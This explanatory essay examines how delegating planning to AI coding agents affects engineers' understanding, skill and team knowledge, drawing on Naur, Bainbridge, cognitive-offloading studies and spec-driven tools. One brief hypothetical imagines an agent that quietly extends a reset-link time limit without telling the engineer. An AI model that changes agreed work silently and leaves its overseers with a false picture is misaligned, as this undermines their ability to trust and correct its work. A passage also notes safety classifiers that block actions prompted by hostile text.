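# Delegating software planning to AI: effects on engineers' understanding and skill

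## What is delegated when an AI agent plans a software change

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase (the source files that make up a program), edits those files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until a task is done. Widely used examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Earlier AI programming tools suggested the next few lines while an engineer typed. A coding agent can turn a one-sentence instruction into a working change across a dozen files, but to do so it has to make many decisions that the instruction left open.

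Much of what an AI agent decides when it changes software is planning. A plan sets out the approach, the steps and how to tell when the change is complete, before the code exists. Engineers used to plan changes themselves, in a document, on a whiteboard or in their heads as they typed, and they can now delegate the planning along with the coding. They disagree about what they lose by doing so. Some argue that engineers come to understand a system by working out how to change it, so those who stop planning will lose their understanding of their own software and, in time, the ability to design it. Others argue that an engineer who sets the goal and checks a written plan keeps the knowledge that matters and can safely leave the rest to the agent.

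### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is built around a large language model, which can only produce text. A surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes how this works in OpenDev, an open-source agent that runs in a command-line window. The model reasons about the task and outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file, running a command or fetching a web page. The harness carries out the request and returns the output to the model, which reasons again with the new information. OpenDev can also run a separate thinking phase and a self-critique before each action. It condenses the older parts of a session when the session approaches the limit of what the model can process at once.

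The agent can read the output of a failed test, so it can correct many of its own mistakes without going back to the engineer. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that receive a task description and then plan an approach, explore the codebase and change several files by themselves. Some planning therefore happens in every session, whether or not anybody reads it.

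### One change, from request to merged code

Suppose a website has accounts and a login page but no way to recover a forgotten password. The documentation for Kiro, a programming environment from Amazon Web Services, includes a sample prompt for a login system in *Requirements-First Workflow*. The prompt describes password recovery only as "reset forgotten passwords", so every other detail of the feature must come from elsewhere.

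The first step is to specify the goal in more detail. Most sites handle a password reset by emailing the user a link, but less obvious cases also need decisions. Someone has to decide whether to tell a visitor that the address they entered has no account. The message helps an honest user who mistyped, but it equally helps an attacker trying to learn which addresses have accounts. Someone also has to decide whether a reset logs the user out on every other device, which matters a great deal if the user is resetting the password because a thief has the old one.

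The next decision is the approach. The link must carry a token, a string that nobody can guess, as proof that the person clicking it received the email. The site can generate a random token and record it in the database, or it can issue a cryptographically signed token that contains its own expiry time. A signed token needs no database record, but cancelling a single link then requires an extra mechanism. If the site records tokens, the data model (the structure in which a program keeps its information) needs a new table with the token, the user, the expiry time and a mark for used links. A careful designer would store only a hash of the token, a scrambled form from which nobody can recover the original, so that a thief with a copy of the database cannot use the outstanding links.

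The next decision is which files to change. The limit on repeated requests could go in the new reset code or in the shared code that already protects the login page, but the second option also changes how login behaves. The engineer or agent writes the code only after making these decisions. Tests then check that expired and used links fail and that an unknown address gets the right reply. Choosing the tests is another decision, and it usually determines when the work counts as finished. The author then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can read and comment on, and somebody merges it into the main codebase.

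The original request settles very few of these choices. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* gives the example of a prompt to add photo sharing to an app, which leaves the model to guess at potentially thousands of unstated requirements. Some of the guesses will be wrong, and engineers often find out only when the implementation is well under way. OpenAI's *Best practices*, a guide to Codex, recommends a fuller prompt that states the goal, the relevant context, the constraints and what must be true when the task is done. An engineer who follows that advice for the password reset has settled the goal and some of the tests. The agent still chooses the approach and the data model, unless the engineer lists them among the constraints.

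Written plans cover much of this middle ground. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) screened 36,710 projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and found 85 plan files in 10 of them. The files mostly held implementation steps, file names and locations, and instructions for testing. One project supplied 77.6% of the files, so the sample reflects one team's habits more than general practice. Most of the files appeared in a single commit (one saved batch of changes) and their projects never updated them, so such a plan serves one job and then goes out of date, if anyone keeps it.

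### How plan approval works

In plan approval, the agent drafts a plan and a person accepts it or sends it back. Several vendors build this into their agents as a "plan mode", and their versions are very similar. Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026) explain in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* that the mode restricts the agent's tools, so it can search the codebase and read documentation but cannot modify the project. The agent also asks clarifying questions before it proposes a strategy. Bui reports the same restriction in OpenDev, where the model has only read-only tools in planning mode.

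According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's agent in plan mode reads files, runs shell commands to explore and writes a plan. In nearly all sessions, the harness blocks edits to the source until the user approves the plan. The user can approve it and let the agent work without routine interruptions, approve it and review each edit separately, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. They can also rewrite the plan in a text editor.

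For the password reset, the agent would read the login code, find the users table and the email module, and perhaps ask how long a link should last. Planning tools are normally designed to ask such questions. When GitHub (2026) introduced plan mode in Copilot CLI, it described a tool that the agent uses to confirm assumptions about scope and ask for input on design decisions before the user reviews the plan. An engineer who answers "one hour" has made one decision. The agent decides on the hash, what happens to other open sessions and where to put the request limit, and the engineer may study or skim those decisions in the finished plan.

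The software cannot distinguish between these two readers. In Claude Code, the key combination that normally switches between modes also approves a plan if the user presses it at the approval prompt, so approval can take less than a second. The user also has to select plan mode. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. The classifier blocks actions that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to stem from hostile text the agent has read. These are safety checks, so they would not catch a poor choice of data model.

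### Specifications that the agent drafts

A specification, or spec, states in writing what software must do, why, and how to check that it does. Spec-driven development produces a spec, then a plan, then a task list before an agent writes code. The best-known toolkit for this is GitHub's open-source Spec Kit, which GitHub says works with 30 agents.

In Spec Kit, a person writes a short description of what to build and why, and the agent expands it into a detailed spec. The person then names the technologies, the architecture and any constraints, and the agent writes the technical plan, splits it into small tasks and carries them out. In the worked example in GitHub's *Quick Start Guide*, a team productivity application, the prompt for the whole specification is just over forty words long and the prompt for the technical plan is about two dozen.

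The engineer's remaining job is to check the agent's work. GitHub tells users, "The AI generates the artifacts; you ensure they're right." The full sequence of commands includes three that give the engineer some help with this. One has the agent ask about anything the spec leaves vague, another produces a checklist of quality criteria for a reviewer to tick, and a third reports contradictions between the spec, the plan and the task list. If any boxes on the checklist are unticked, the agent asks before it starts to build. The shorter sequence, which GitHub suggests for smaller features, leaves out all three commands.

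Kiro follows a similar order with three files. The first holds requirements in a fixed form. For the password reset, one might read "When a user opens a link more than an hour old, the system shall reject it." The second holds the design, including the data model and testing strategy, and the third holds the tasks. In the standard workflow, the engineer reviews and confirms each file before Kiro generates the next. Some users found this slow. Sharma, in *Specs just got faster (and smarter)*, concedes that when the engineer already has a clear idea of the feature, step-by-step approval "can feel like more process than the problem requires".

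Kiro responded with a faster mode. Its *Quick Spec* describes how the software first asks a few questions, then writes all three files without stopping for approval between them. Engineers can read the files afterwards, and Kiro still recommends the slower workflow for unfamiliar or high-stakes features. But both workflows produce files with the same names and format, so a colleague who finds a complete set of requirements in a repository cannot infer that a person wrote them, or that anyone read them before the code appeared. This matters for the claim that specifications preserve a team's design knowledge, because they can do so only if people read and understand them.

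### Four ways to divide the planning

Classifying delegation by what the engineer did before the code existed is more useful than classifying it by the tool's features, which don't determine who did the planning. Two engineers can use the same plan mode, for example, but one argues over every step while the other approves the plan with a keypress.

| Arrangement | What the person does before the code exists | Example: the password reset |
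|---|---|---|
| The person writes the plan | Chooses the approach, data model, files and tests | Specifies a hashed single-use token and a one-hour limit, then has the agent write the code |
| Person and agent draft it together | Proposes, answers, objects and rewrites | Proposes an emailed link, learns from the agent that other sessions would stay open, and decides to close them |
| The agent drafts and the person approves | Reads the plan, then accepts it or sends it back | Reads eight steps and accepts them |
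| The agent plans and executes without review | States the request | Sees the feature once it works |

In the last arrangement someone may still read the finished code, but nobody looks at the plan while it is cheap to change.

All four arrangements occur in practice. Park and colleagues observed 19 experienced developers at work and then analysed 102 discussion threads on Reddit. One developer in the threads supplied pseudocode (a rough prose outline of a program) for the agent to fill in, partly in order to know the design of the codebase. Another drafted a solution and then had the AI look for flaws in it. A third had one model write the plan and a second model criticise it until the two agreed, which can leave the person with only the plan to approve, or with nothing to do at all. Usage logs and surveys are better evidence than a few threads of how often developers choose each arrangement.

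Companies and researchers often say they keep a "human in the loop", which can describe any of the first three arrangements. The phrase covers both an engineer who designed the token scheme and one who accepted it after a glance. A result about engineers who write plans is therefore weak evidence about engineers who approve them, even when studies of both groups use the same phrase.

Who writes the plan matters more with coding agents than it did with older automation, because the plan also serves as the instructions for building the software. Engineers who supervise an autopilot or an industrial robot first decide what they want and then translate it into commands. Park and colleagues found that with coding agents the second step mostly disappears, because the agent acts directly on a plan in ordinary language.

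### Three different losses

People who worry about delegating planning often describe engineers as "losing touch" or "getting rusty". These phrases cover at least three losses, which can occur separately.

Codebase understanding is the ability to explain, predict and safely change a particular system. An engineer who approved the agent's plan for the password reset may not know that old sessions stay open after a reset, and may find out from a customer complaint. The same engineer might be able to design a good reset feature from scratch. The engineer lacks knowledge of this system, which a few hours with the code could restore.

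Individual skill is the general ability to design, write and debug software, which engineers take from one job to the next. A beginner who has always had an agent design data models may never learn to do it (a failure of skill formation), and a veteran who stops designing them may get worse at it (skill atrophy). Either could still know the current codebase well from reading the agent's work closely. Rereading the code will not build or restore the skill, because that takes practice.

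Team knowledge is what a group knows about a system, including the reasons for its design and who to ask about each part. A team can lose it even if every remaining engineer is skilled and understands their own work. If one person planned the password reset alone and then left the company, the remaining engineers may not know why the request limit sits in the shared login code, and the next engineer may move it and expose the login page. This can happen without AI, but if an agent planned the change, nobody may ever have known the reason.

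Researchers need different evidence for each loss. A quiz an hour after a programming task can show whether people understand the program they built, but an hour is too short for a veteran's skills to fade. To detect atrophy, researchers would have to test the same people without AI over months, preferably on code that is new to them, so that familiarity with one system is not mistaken for skill. Neither test measures team knowledge, which researchers would have to study by looking at what the team wrote down, or at what happens to the project when the person who approved the plan is no longer there to ask.

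## The argument that planning is how engineers come to understand a system

The argument that engineers come to understand a system by working out how to change it draws on about forty years of work in computer science and psychology. No single author makes the whole argument, and most of the contributors were not writing about AI.

1. To understand a program is to hold a "theory" of it, which nobody can fully write down. Naur (1985) argued this in *Programming as Theory Building*.
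2. People remember what they work out for themselves better than what they read. Psychologists call this the generation effect, and Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues (2018) review the evidence in *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*.
3. People who use a tool to avoid part of a mental task remember less of it afterwards. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) tested this in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*.
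4. Planning is where engineers do most of the thinking that builds a theory, so those who delegate it give up most of the understanding. This is an inference from the first three steps, and none of those authors tested it.
5. Engineers who only supervise still need the knowledge and skill to step in when something goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983) made this point about industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*.
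6. If a whole team works this way, its understanding falls further and further behind its software, until nobody can change the system safely. Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, described this in 2026 under the name of cognitive debt.

The fourth step is the weakest, because an engineer could accept the others and still think that coding or debugging teaches more than planning does.

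### Naur's theory and the second compiler team

Naur, a computer scientist at Copenhagen University, first gave his paper as a keynote address in 1984. He thought that programmers' main product was the knowledge in their own heads, and he objected to the common view that it was text, meaning code and documents.

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For Ryle, people have a theory of something if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. This requires more than knowing the general rules. In Naur's example, someone who has Newton's theory of mechanics knows the central laws and can also see that they apply to both a pendulum and a planet.

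Naur listed three abilities of a programmer who has the theory of a program. First, the programmer can explain how each part of the program relates to the world outside it. In the password reset, this includes knowing that the emailed token is meant to prove the visitor can read the account holder's email. Second, the programmer can explain why each part is the way it is, such as why the database holds only a hash of the token.

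The last ability is to respond well to a request for a change. Suppose the company later wants people to log in by clicking an emailed link instead of using a password. An engineer who has the theory will see that this is nearly the same problem as the reset, and can reuse the token table with a shorter time limit. An engineer without it may build a second token system. Both versions pass their tests, but the second leaves two places to fix whenever somebody finds a security flaw. Naur thought that nobody could reduce this ability to rules, because it depends on seeing that a new demand resembles something the program already does. People recognise such resemblances much as they recognise faces, without being able to state the criteria.

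His main evidence is a story about two teams. Group A had written a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, and it worked very well. Group B decided to build on that work to write a compiler for a slightly extended version of the same language on a different computer. It received the full annotated code, much written discussion of the design, and a promise of personal advice. Group B then sent its designs for the new features to group A for review. In several major cases, the designs did not use facilities that the compiler already had and that the documentation covered at length. Instead, they added patches that would have destroyed the compiler's "power and simplicity". Group A's members spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

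With this help, group B finished its compiler. Other programmers in the same organisation later took it over without guidance from group A. After about ten years, a member of group A found that the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

Naur also described a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help. Other programmers, who ran the system at particular sites with documentation and full guidance from the producer, regularly got stuck on problems that the first group could easily solve.

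Both stories come from Naur's own experience or from people with first-hand contact. He did not identify the teams, and the only judges of group B's proposals were the people whose design those proposals departed from. Even so, the stories are good evidence that documents can fail to convey a design to a capable and motivated team. They are weaker evidence for Naur's conclusion that rebuilding a theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible". He also wrote that such an attempt might produce a theory different from the original. That theory may still be good enough for making safe changes.

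The blogger codepoetics, in *Holding A Theory*, replies to Naur that the theory is "not wholly intransmissible", because the code carries traces of it. The blogger thinks language models are unusually good at following these traces, even though they have no theory of their own. If so, an engineer who has forgotten the reason for a design could ask an agent to work it out. The agent should succeed with the hashed token, since hashing tokens is standard security practice. It would probably fail with a one-hour time limit that somebody chose after a phone call with one large customer, unless someone wrote the reason down.

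### Working out an answer and reading one

Naur compared learning a program to learning a musical instrument, where students have to play under supervision, not just read about it. Psychologists have measured something related in much simpler tasks. In a typical experiment on the generation effect, some people fill in the missing letters of a word such as "ALC-H-L" while others read the whole word. Those who filled in the letters usually remember more on a later test. Chen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier results) of 86 studies that found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. According to *Generation and the subjective feeling of “aha!” are independently related to learning*, the effect also appears when people find the solution to a problem instead of seeing it, and it grows as the delay before the test gets longer. That is encouraging for the argument about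 planning, because engineers often return to code months later.

However, producing an answer seems to help only when people can connect it to something they already know. The pooled results cited in *From Thought to Senses* show a generation effect for words and numbers but none for nonwords. Chen and colleagues argue that the effect reverses for beginners who face complex material, which they define by the number of interdependent elements a learner has to hold in mind at once. A beginner who solves 2x + 5 = 3 has to hold a dozen or more, while an expert recognises the whole equation as one familiar item. In Chen and colleagues' geometry experiments, beginners remembered formulae better when they produced them, but when the task was to use the formulae to solve problems, they learned more by studying worked solutions than by solving the problems themselves. More expert learners did better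 by producing the answer in both tasks.

Designing even a password reset involves many elements that depend on one another, such as the type of token and the data model. If the geometry results carry over to software, an experienced engineer would learn more by writing the plan, but a beginner might learn more from reading a good one. This is a problem for anyone who wants junior engineers in particular to plan everything by hand. It does not support approving a plan without studying it, as many people do, because the beginners in these experiments had to study the worked solutions. Those solutions were also correct, which an agent's plan may not be. Several of the key experiments are by Chen and Sweller, who also co-wrote the review and were working with the theory it defends.

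The size of the effect also depends on whether the same people do both tasks. *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry* reports a meta-analysis by McCurdy and colleagues, in which the memory advantage for produced items was 0.144 when each person produced some items and read others, but 0.073 when one group produced everything and another read everything. This may be because people who switch between the two tasks give extra attention to the items they must produce and less to the items they only read. An engineer who plans the difficult changes and delegates the routine ones is in a similar position, and may remember the routine ones especially badly. The smaller figure is a better guide for comparing two engineers who each stick to one way of working.

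### What people remember after using a tool

The experiments on cognitive offloading come closer to delegation, because participants could choose how much of the work to leave to the tool. Grinschgl and colleagues gave students a tablet that showed a pattern of 12 pictures in one window and an empty grid in another. The students had to copy the pattern into the grid, but could see only one window at a time. They could memorise several pictures before switching windows, or memorise fewer and switch more often. For half of them, the pattern took two seconds to appear, which made looking again slower. At the end, the students took an unexpected memory test. Each of the three experiments had 172 participants.

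In the first experiment, students who could look without waiting looked 3.6 times per pattern on average, while those who had to wait looked 2.3 times. The students who didn't have to wait also worked faster, taking 49 seconds per pattern compared with 55, not counting the enforced delays. But in the surprise test they put 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 7.1 for the students who had to wait.

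Knowing about the test did not remove this effect on memory. In the second experiment, which used eight pictures, half the students knew a test was coming. They looked less often and remembered more, but those among them who could look without waiting still placed fewer pictures correctly than those who had to wait (5.2 against 6.3). A warning had its largest effect in the third experiment, where Grinschgl and colleagues made some students copy one picture at a time, so that they had to offload as much as possible.

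| Pictures placed correctly, out of 12 | Not told of the test | Told of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose how often to look | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Had to copy one picture at a time | 1.8 | 4.2 |

Students who had to offload but were warned about a test scored more than twice as high as those who were not warned, and nearly as high as the students who chose for themselves. They still did somewhat worse than the students who chose at recognising which pictures they had seen. They also took longer, about 45 seconds per pattern compared with 35 for those who had to offload without a warning.

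An engineer who will have to repair the password reset during an outage also knows that their memory of it may be tested. The third experiment suggests that this engineer could approve an agent's plan and still remember much of it if they read it with the aim of remembering. But reading this way would take time, and speed is a large part of the reason to delegate. People may also misjudge this trade-off. *Get the unbalance right* summarises research in which people offloaded more than they needed to, and offloaded more if an earlier task had allowed offloading.

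Remembering pictures is very different from understanding software. A picture's position in a grid is arbitrary, but the parts of a program exist for reasons that help people remember and reconstruct them. However, every student had to handle every picture, while an engineer who delegates a plan may never learn that there was a decision to make. Offloading can also free attention for something else. Grinschgl and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who saved one set of information on a device remembered the next set better. Supporters of delegation can fairly argue that an engineer who forgets how the token table works may understand the customers better as a result.

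### The skills a supervisor needs

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about the control rooms of process plants. She described the aim of automation as replacing human "manual control, planning and problem solving", so her argument covers planning as well as manual work. Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. One of these is taking over when the automation fails. The operator then needs more skill than usual because something unusual has gone wrong, but has had months of reduced practice.

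She argued that knowledge would fade or fail to form because people retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often, and because the kind of knowledge an operator needs "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". Classroom teaching without practice would not replace that experience. She worried that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

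Several of her smaller points apply closely to plan approval. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A required approval step has the same flaw when an engineer can complete it with one keypress. She also observed that people who follow a computer's advice get no practice at thinking and react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, the supervisor cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. An engineer reviewing the plan of an agent that has just read forty files has much the same problem.

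The main difference between a control room and a software team is how much time people have to understand the system before they act. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get a feel for the state of the plant, and that someone who has to take over suddenly can't do this. A software engineer can usually spend an afternoon reading the code before changing it. Her argument therefore applies most strongly to outages and security incidents, when engineers don't have that time. Her paper is also short, draws on only a handful of earlier studies, and does not measure how much skill is lost. Later studies have tested how automation affects skill.

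### Cognitive debt

Bainbridge was concerned with the individual operator, whereas Storey is concerned with the team. She starts from Naur's idea of a program's theory and writes that, for a large program, the theory lies in fragments across many people's minds. She defines cognitive debt as the accumulated gap between a system's changing structure and the team's shared understanding of how and why it works and how to change it. The term is modelled on technical debt, engineers' name for hasty choices in the code that make later changes harder. A team can build up cognitive debt without technical debt if an agent writes clean, readable code that nobody on the team has thought about. Storey's *Cognitive debt* distinguishes this debt from cognitive load, the strain developers feel in the moment, and mentions a third kind of debt, intent debt, which refers to reasons that nobody recorded.

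Storey's main example comes from an entrepreneurship course in which student teams built software products over a semester. By week seven or eight, one team could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students first blamed technical debt, citing messy code, poor architecture and rushed work. When Storey questioned them further, she found that nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to fit together.

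This is an anecdote that a witness chose because it illustrated a point. It is good evidence that a team can get into this state, and it gives researchers an idea of what to look for, but it cannot show how common the problem is or what caused it. Storey does not compare the team with others on the course that kept going. She also does not say how much of the software an AI planned or wrote, or whether the students did any planning of their own before they started. Inexperienced teams in a hurry produced tangled software long before coding agents existed, and the rush could have caused both the messy code and the missing explanations. In a stronger study, researchers would ask every team the same design questions in week four, then record which teams could still make an assigned change in week eight.

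Storey reports that several practitioners, including the programmer Simon Willison, responded to her first post with similar accounts of getting lost in their own projects and finding it harder to add features with confidence. These reports make the problem more plausible, but people who have not had it are less likely to join the discussion. Others, including Michael Würsch, objected that the problem was just poor engineering, which clear specifications, careful reviews and thorough tests should prevent. Storey agrees in principle, but replies that AI makes new structure so easy to produce that even a disciplined team has to hold back to keep its understanding up to date.

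Researchers use the term in different ways. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, found that some use it for a decline in individual skill after repeated delegation, and others, including Storey, for a loss of team knowledge. A finding about students who stop thinking for themselves is therefore not evidence about a team of skilled engineers who have lost track of their code.

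### Engineers also forget code they wrote by hand

Warnings about delegation often assume that engineers who do the work themselves continue to understand it. In *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues (2018) tested how long that understanding lasts. They asked 60 open-source developers to choose a file they had worked on and rate, without looking at it, how well they still knew it. They then compared the ratings with the projects' records of who had changed what and when.

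For developers who had worked on a file only once, familiarity declined roughly along the forgetting curve described by the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, R = e^(−t/s). R is the share still remembered, t is the number of days since the person last worked on the material, and s is the strength of the memory. Krüger and colleagues estimated s at 65 for these developers, which implies that they lose half their familiarity after about 45 days and three-quarters after 90. An engineer who planned and coded the password reset alone in January and didn't return to it would be about half as familiar with it by mid-February.

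The estimate is rough because it rests on 27 people's ratings of their own knowledge, which can be wrong. For *What Developers (Care to) Recall*, Krüger and Hebig (2020) questioned 17 developers about systems they had worked on, most of them small, and then went through the code with each developer to check the answers. The developers got about 80% right, and the researchers found no clear link between the number of days since a developer had edited the code and how well they answered questions about it. Developers may therefore forget hand-written code more slowly than the ratings suggest.

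A fair test of delegation has to compare engineers who delegated the planning with engineers who did it themselves, and measure what they remember at the time they need it. If both groups have forgotten most of a change after six months, it matters little who planned it. But the long-delay result for the generation effect suggests that it could still matter, because the advantage of having produced something may grow even while people forget most of it.

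### Whether planning in particular does the work

The best evidence that engineers come to understand a system by planning it also comes from Krüger and Hebig. The developers they studied did well on questions about the architecture, the purpose of each file and what data it changed. They did worst on details such as the parameters of a single method (a named block of code), where 55% to 75% of answers were correct, and on facts such as file size. They mostly remembered the kind of thing that engineers decide in a plan. But they had also written the code, so they may have learned the architecture by building it. They also remembered best what they considered important, and people can consider a design important without having planned it.

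Naur's work supports the argument against delegating planning less than people who cite it might expect. He used "programming" for design and implementation together and never claimed that the design phase builds the theory. He also denied that theory building has any fixed order, and rejected methods that prescribe a sequence of steps and documents. His compiler example doesn't fit the argument well either, because group B did plan its own changes. It planned them badly because it did not yet have the theory, and group A caught the mistakes in review. Group A's members could judge a plan they had not written because they had built the original compiler. The programmers who diagnosed faults in his other example had followed their system since the design stage, but they had also spent years doing that diagnostic work.

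Bainbridge's point about feedback suggests one reason engineers might learn little from a plan until somebody carries it out. Suppose an engineer sets a one-hour limit on reset links, but the site's email module sometimes delays messages for longer than that. Someone who writes and tests the code may discover the delay and so learn something new about both the email module and the reset. If an agent finds the delay and extends the limit without telling the engineer, the engineer will still believe the original plan works.

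Studies of familiarity give some support to the idea that engineers learn code by working on it. *Do You Remember This Source Code?* found a correlation of 0.67 between familiarity and the number of days on which a developer had changed the file, and 0.55 between familiarity and the share of the code that the developer had written. Keeping track of other people's changes had almost no relation to familiarity (0.04). That is discouraging for engineers who hope to keep up by reading an agent's work, though some developers may only have meant that they glanced at notifications. *Breaks and Code Quality* (2023) cites a similar result by Fritz and colleagues, who questioned 19 Java developers and found that those who worked on a file regularly knew it better. But each recorded change combined planning, typing and debugging, and developers may return most often to the files they already know.

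Programmers give mixed explanations of what helps them understand code. Oertel and colleagues interviewed 33 people who had just written one small program by hand and another with a language model. Five thought their own mistakes had taught them where the code was likely to go wrong, and two said understanding came mainly from writing and reworking code. Eight others found the model's code harder to understand because it differed from what they had expected. Engineers who had planned the approach themselves might have been surprised less often, so this last explanation fits the argument for planning better than the other two.

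To settle the matter, researchers would have to vary planning and coding separately. Participants would either plan a change and code it, plan it and have an agent write the code, write the code from an agent's plan, or delegate both. Weeks later, everyone would make an unexpected change to the same system without AI. If the people who had planned did better whether or not they had written the code, that would be good evidence for the fourth step. If those who had coded from an agent's plan did just as well as those who had planned, engineers who want to understand their systems would have more reason to keep doing some of the coding than to write every plan themselves.

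## The argument that a human-written specification keeps the design knowledge

Supporters of specifications can accept that engineers learn a great deal from coding and still think much of that knowledge isn't worth keeping. In their view, people who steer a system need to know what it is for, what it must never do and which compromises its designers accepted. An engineer learns these things by having to decide them when writing the specification. The specification stays in the repository after the engineer has forgotten the details or left the company. An agent can work out the rest, and redo it if the code turns out badly.

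The argument is that engineers come to understand a design by writing the specification, and that later readers can recover the design from the text. Neither claim is about skill, so a good specification could preserve a team's knowledge of the design while its members' coding and debugging skills faded.

### Documentation as part of design

The classic case for documentation is *A Rational Design Process* (1986), in which Parnas and Clements advised programmers to fake such a process. They thought no team could design software rationally, in the sense of deriving every decision from a complete statement of requirements, because customers don't know exactly what they want, designers learn many facts only while they implement, and outside events change the project halfway through. They still wanted teams to write the documents that a rational process would have produced, and to correct them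 whenever they learned something new. They compared this to the way mathematicians publish a polished proof and leave out the false starts.

Under this method, a decision does not count until it appears in the documents. The requirements document keeps programmers from deciding by accident what is best for the users. It is also "valuable insurance against the costs of personnel turnover", because knowledge of the requirements remains when someone leaves. The team records each alternative it rejected and the reasons, so that a maintainer can look them up years later.

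Parnas and Clements also explained why readers so often find documentation disappointing. Programmers who write it near the end of a project have worked on the system for so long that they take its major decisions for granted. They write down the small details they expect to forget, and newcomers can't follow the result. A specification written before the code at least avoids this problem.

Their evidence was the requirements document for the software of the A-7E, a military aircraft. Years after the software went into service, testers still used the document to choose their tests, and engineers used it to describe what a change could and could not affect. Parnas had co-written the document, and the team had produced it to demonstrate the method, so it is weaker evidence of what an ordinary team should expect than of what careful documentation can achieve.

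### Decision records and intent debt

An architecture decision record is a much shorter document that captures what a team decided, why, and what it chose not to do. Storey (2026) recommends these records in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* as one way to limit intent debt. In her "triple debt" model, technical debt lies in the code, cognitive debt in people's minds, and intent debt in documents that are missing, incomplete or out of date. Engineers can tidy messy code later, but they may never recover a reason that nobody wrote down, so she advises teams to record their reasons when they make the decision. Teams also need these records to rebuild a lost understanding of a system.

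Storey had given similar advice to the students who lost track of their own design. In the Tech Lead Journal interview *From Technical Debt to Triple Debt*, she recalls encouraging them to build with AI and telling them to write down their requirements and architectural decisions. But they were under pressure to move fast in the course and left many of their reasons unrecorded, so their agents didn't have them either. This suggests that telling people to document decisions has little effect when they are in a hurry.

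Supporters of spec-driven development think it gives people a better incentive to write good documentation. *BDD With the Excuses Removed* (2026) argues that once a machine reads the spec, writing a good one "stops being overhead and starts being the work". Parnas and Clements complained that programmers write poor documentation because they don't expect anyone to use it, but an agent uses it immediately. Brooker's *Spec Driven Development isn't Waterfall* (2026) describes a spec as an explicit, versioned statement of requirements and key design choices, which people refine as the project goes on. In his account, people also remain responsible for resolving conflicts between requirements, where their experience matters most. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services, which sells Kiro.

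Farrag (2026) reviews 67 sources in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* and concludes that "specification discipline, not model capability" limits how dependable AI-assisted software can be. Most of the evidence concerns speed, defects and stability. A team could improve on all three with a spec that none of its members remembered, so the review gives little support to the claim that specs preserve understanding.

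### Ten lines for a rate limiter

A rate limiter refuses requests from a customer who sends too many. Suppose an online shop runs on four servers and lets its business customers' software place orders directly. An engineer writes this spec and gives it to an agent:

1. Purpose: stop one customer's traffic from slowing the order database for everyone else.
2. Limit each customer account to 100 requests a minute.
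3. Count by account and not by network address, because some large customers share an address.
4. Never limit payment confirmations. Losing one costs us more than a slow page does.
5. Refuse excess requests with status code 429 ("too many requests") and say how long to wait.
6. Do not queue excess requests. We rejected this because callers retry and create duplicate orders.
7. Add no more than five milliseconds to any request.
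8. Let support staff raise one customer's limit without a new release.
9. Log every refusal with the account and the time.
10. Done when a test account that sends 150 requests in ten seconds gets 50 refusals and a second account gets none.

The engineer has specified the purpose, the limit, who counts as one customer, an exception, a rejected alternative and the completion test, but the agent still has to make several decisions. If the completion test runs against a single server, either option in each row of this table can pass it.

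| Decision left to the agent | Options | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared or per-server counts | One count for all four servers, or one on each | With separate counts, an account can send 400 requests a minute |
| Behaviour when the store that holds the counts fails | Accept every request, or refuse every request | A failed store leaves the database unprotected, or stops all orders |
| Clock source | Each server's clock, or the store's | If the servers' clocks disagree, the limiter may let extra requests through or tell callers to wait too long |
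| When the minute starts | At the account's first request, or continuously over the last 60 seconds | With a minute that starts at the first request, an account can send 199 requests in about two seconds, on either side of a reset |

Suppose every customer starts to receive code 429 and orders stop, and the engineer on call did not write the spec. The engineer first needs to know what the limiter does when it can't reach its store. If it refuses every request, the customers aren't at fault and the engineer should repair the store. The ten lines don't cover this. Parnas and Clements observed that most requirements documents leave behaviour in a partial failure to the programmer. Line 7 makes the gap more serious because the limiter can wait at most five milliseconds for an answer, so a slow store has the same effect as a dead one.

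The engineer can find the answer, or ask an agent to find it, by checking in the code what happens after a failed call to the store. The spec is more useful for choosing a remedy. Line 1 shows that switching the limiter off would expose the order database. Line 4 requires payment confirmations to get through whatever else happens, and line 6 should stop a tired engineer from queueing requests as a quick fix. The engineer could not learn these reasons from code that counts requests and refuses some of them. This is the best argument for a short human-written spec, because most of its contents can't be recovered from the code, and engineers can find most of the missing details there.

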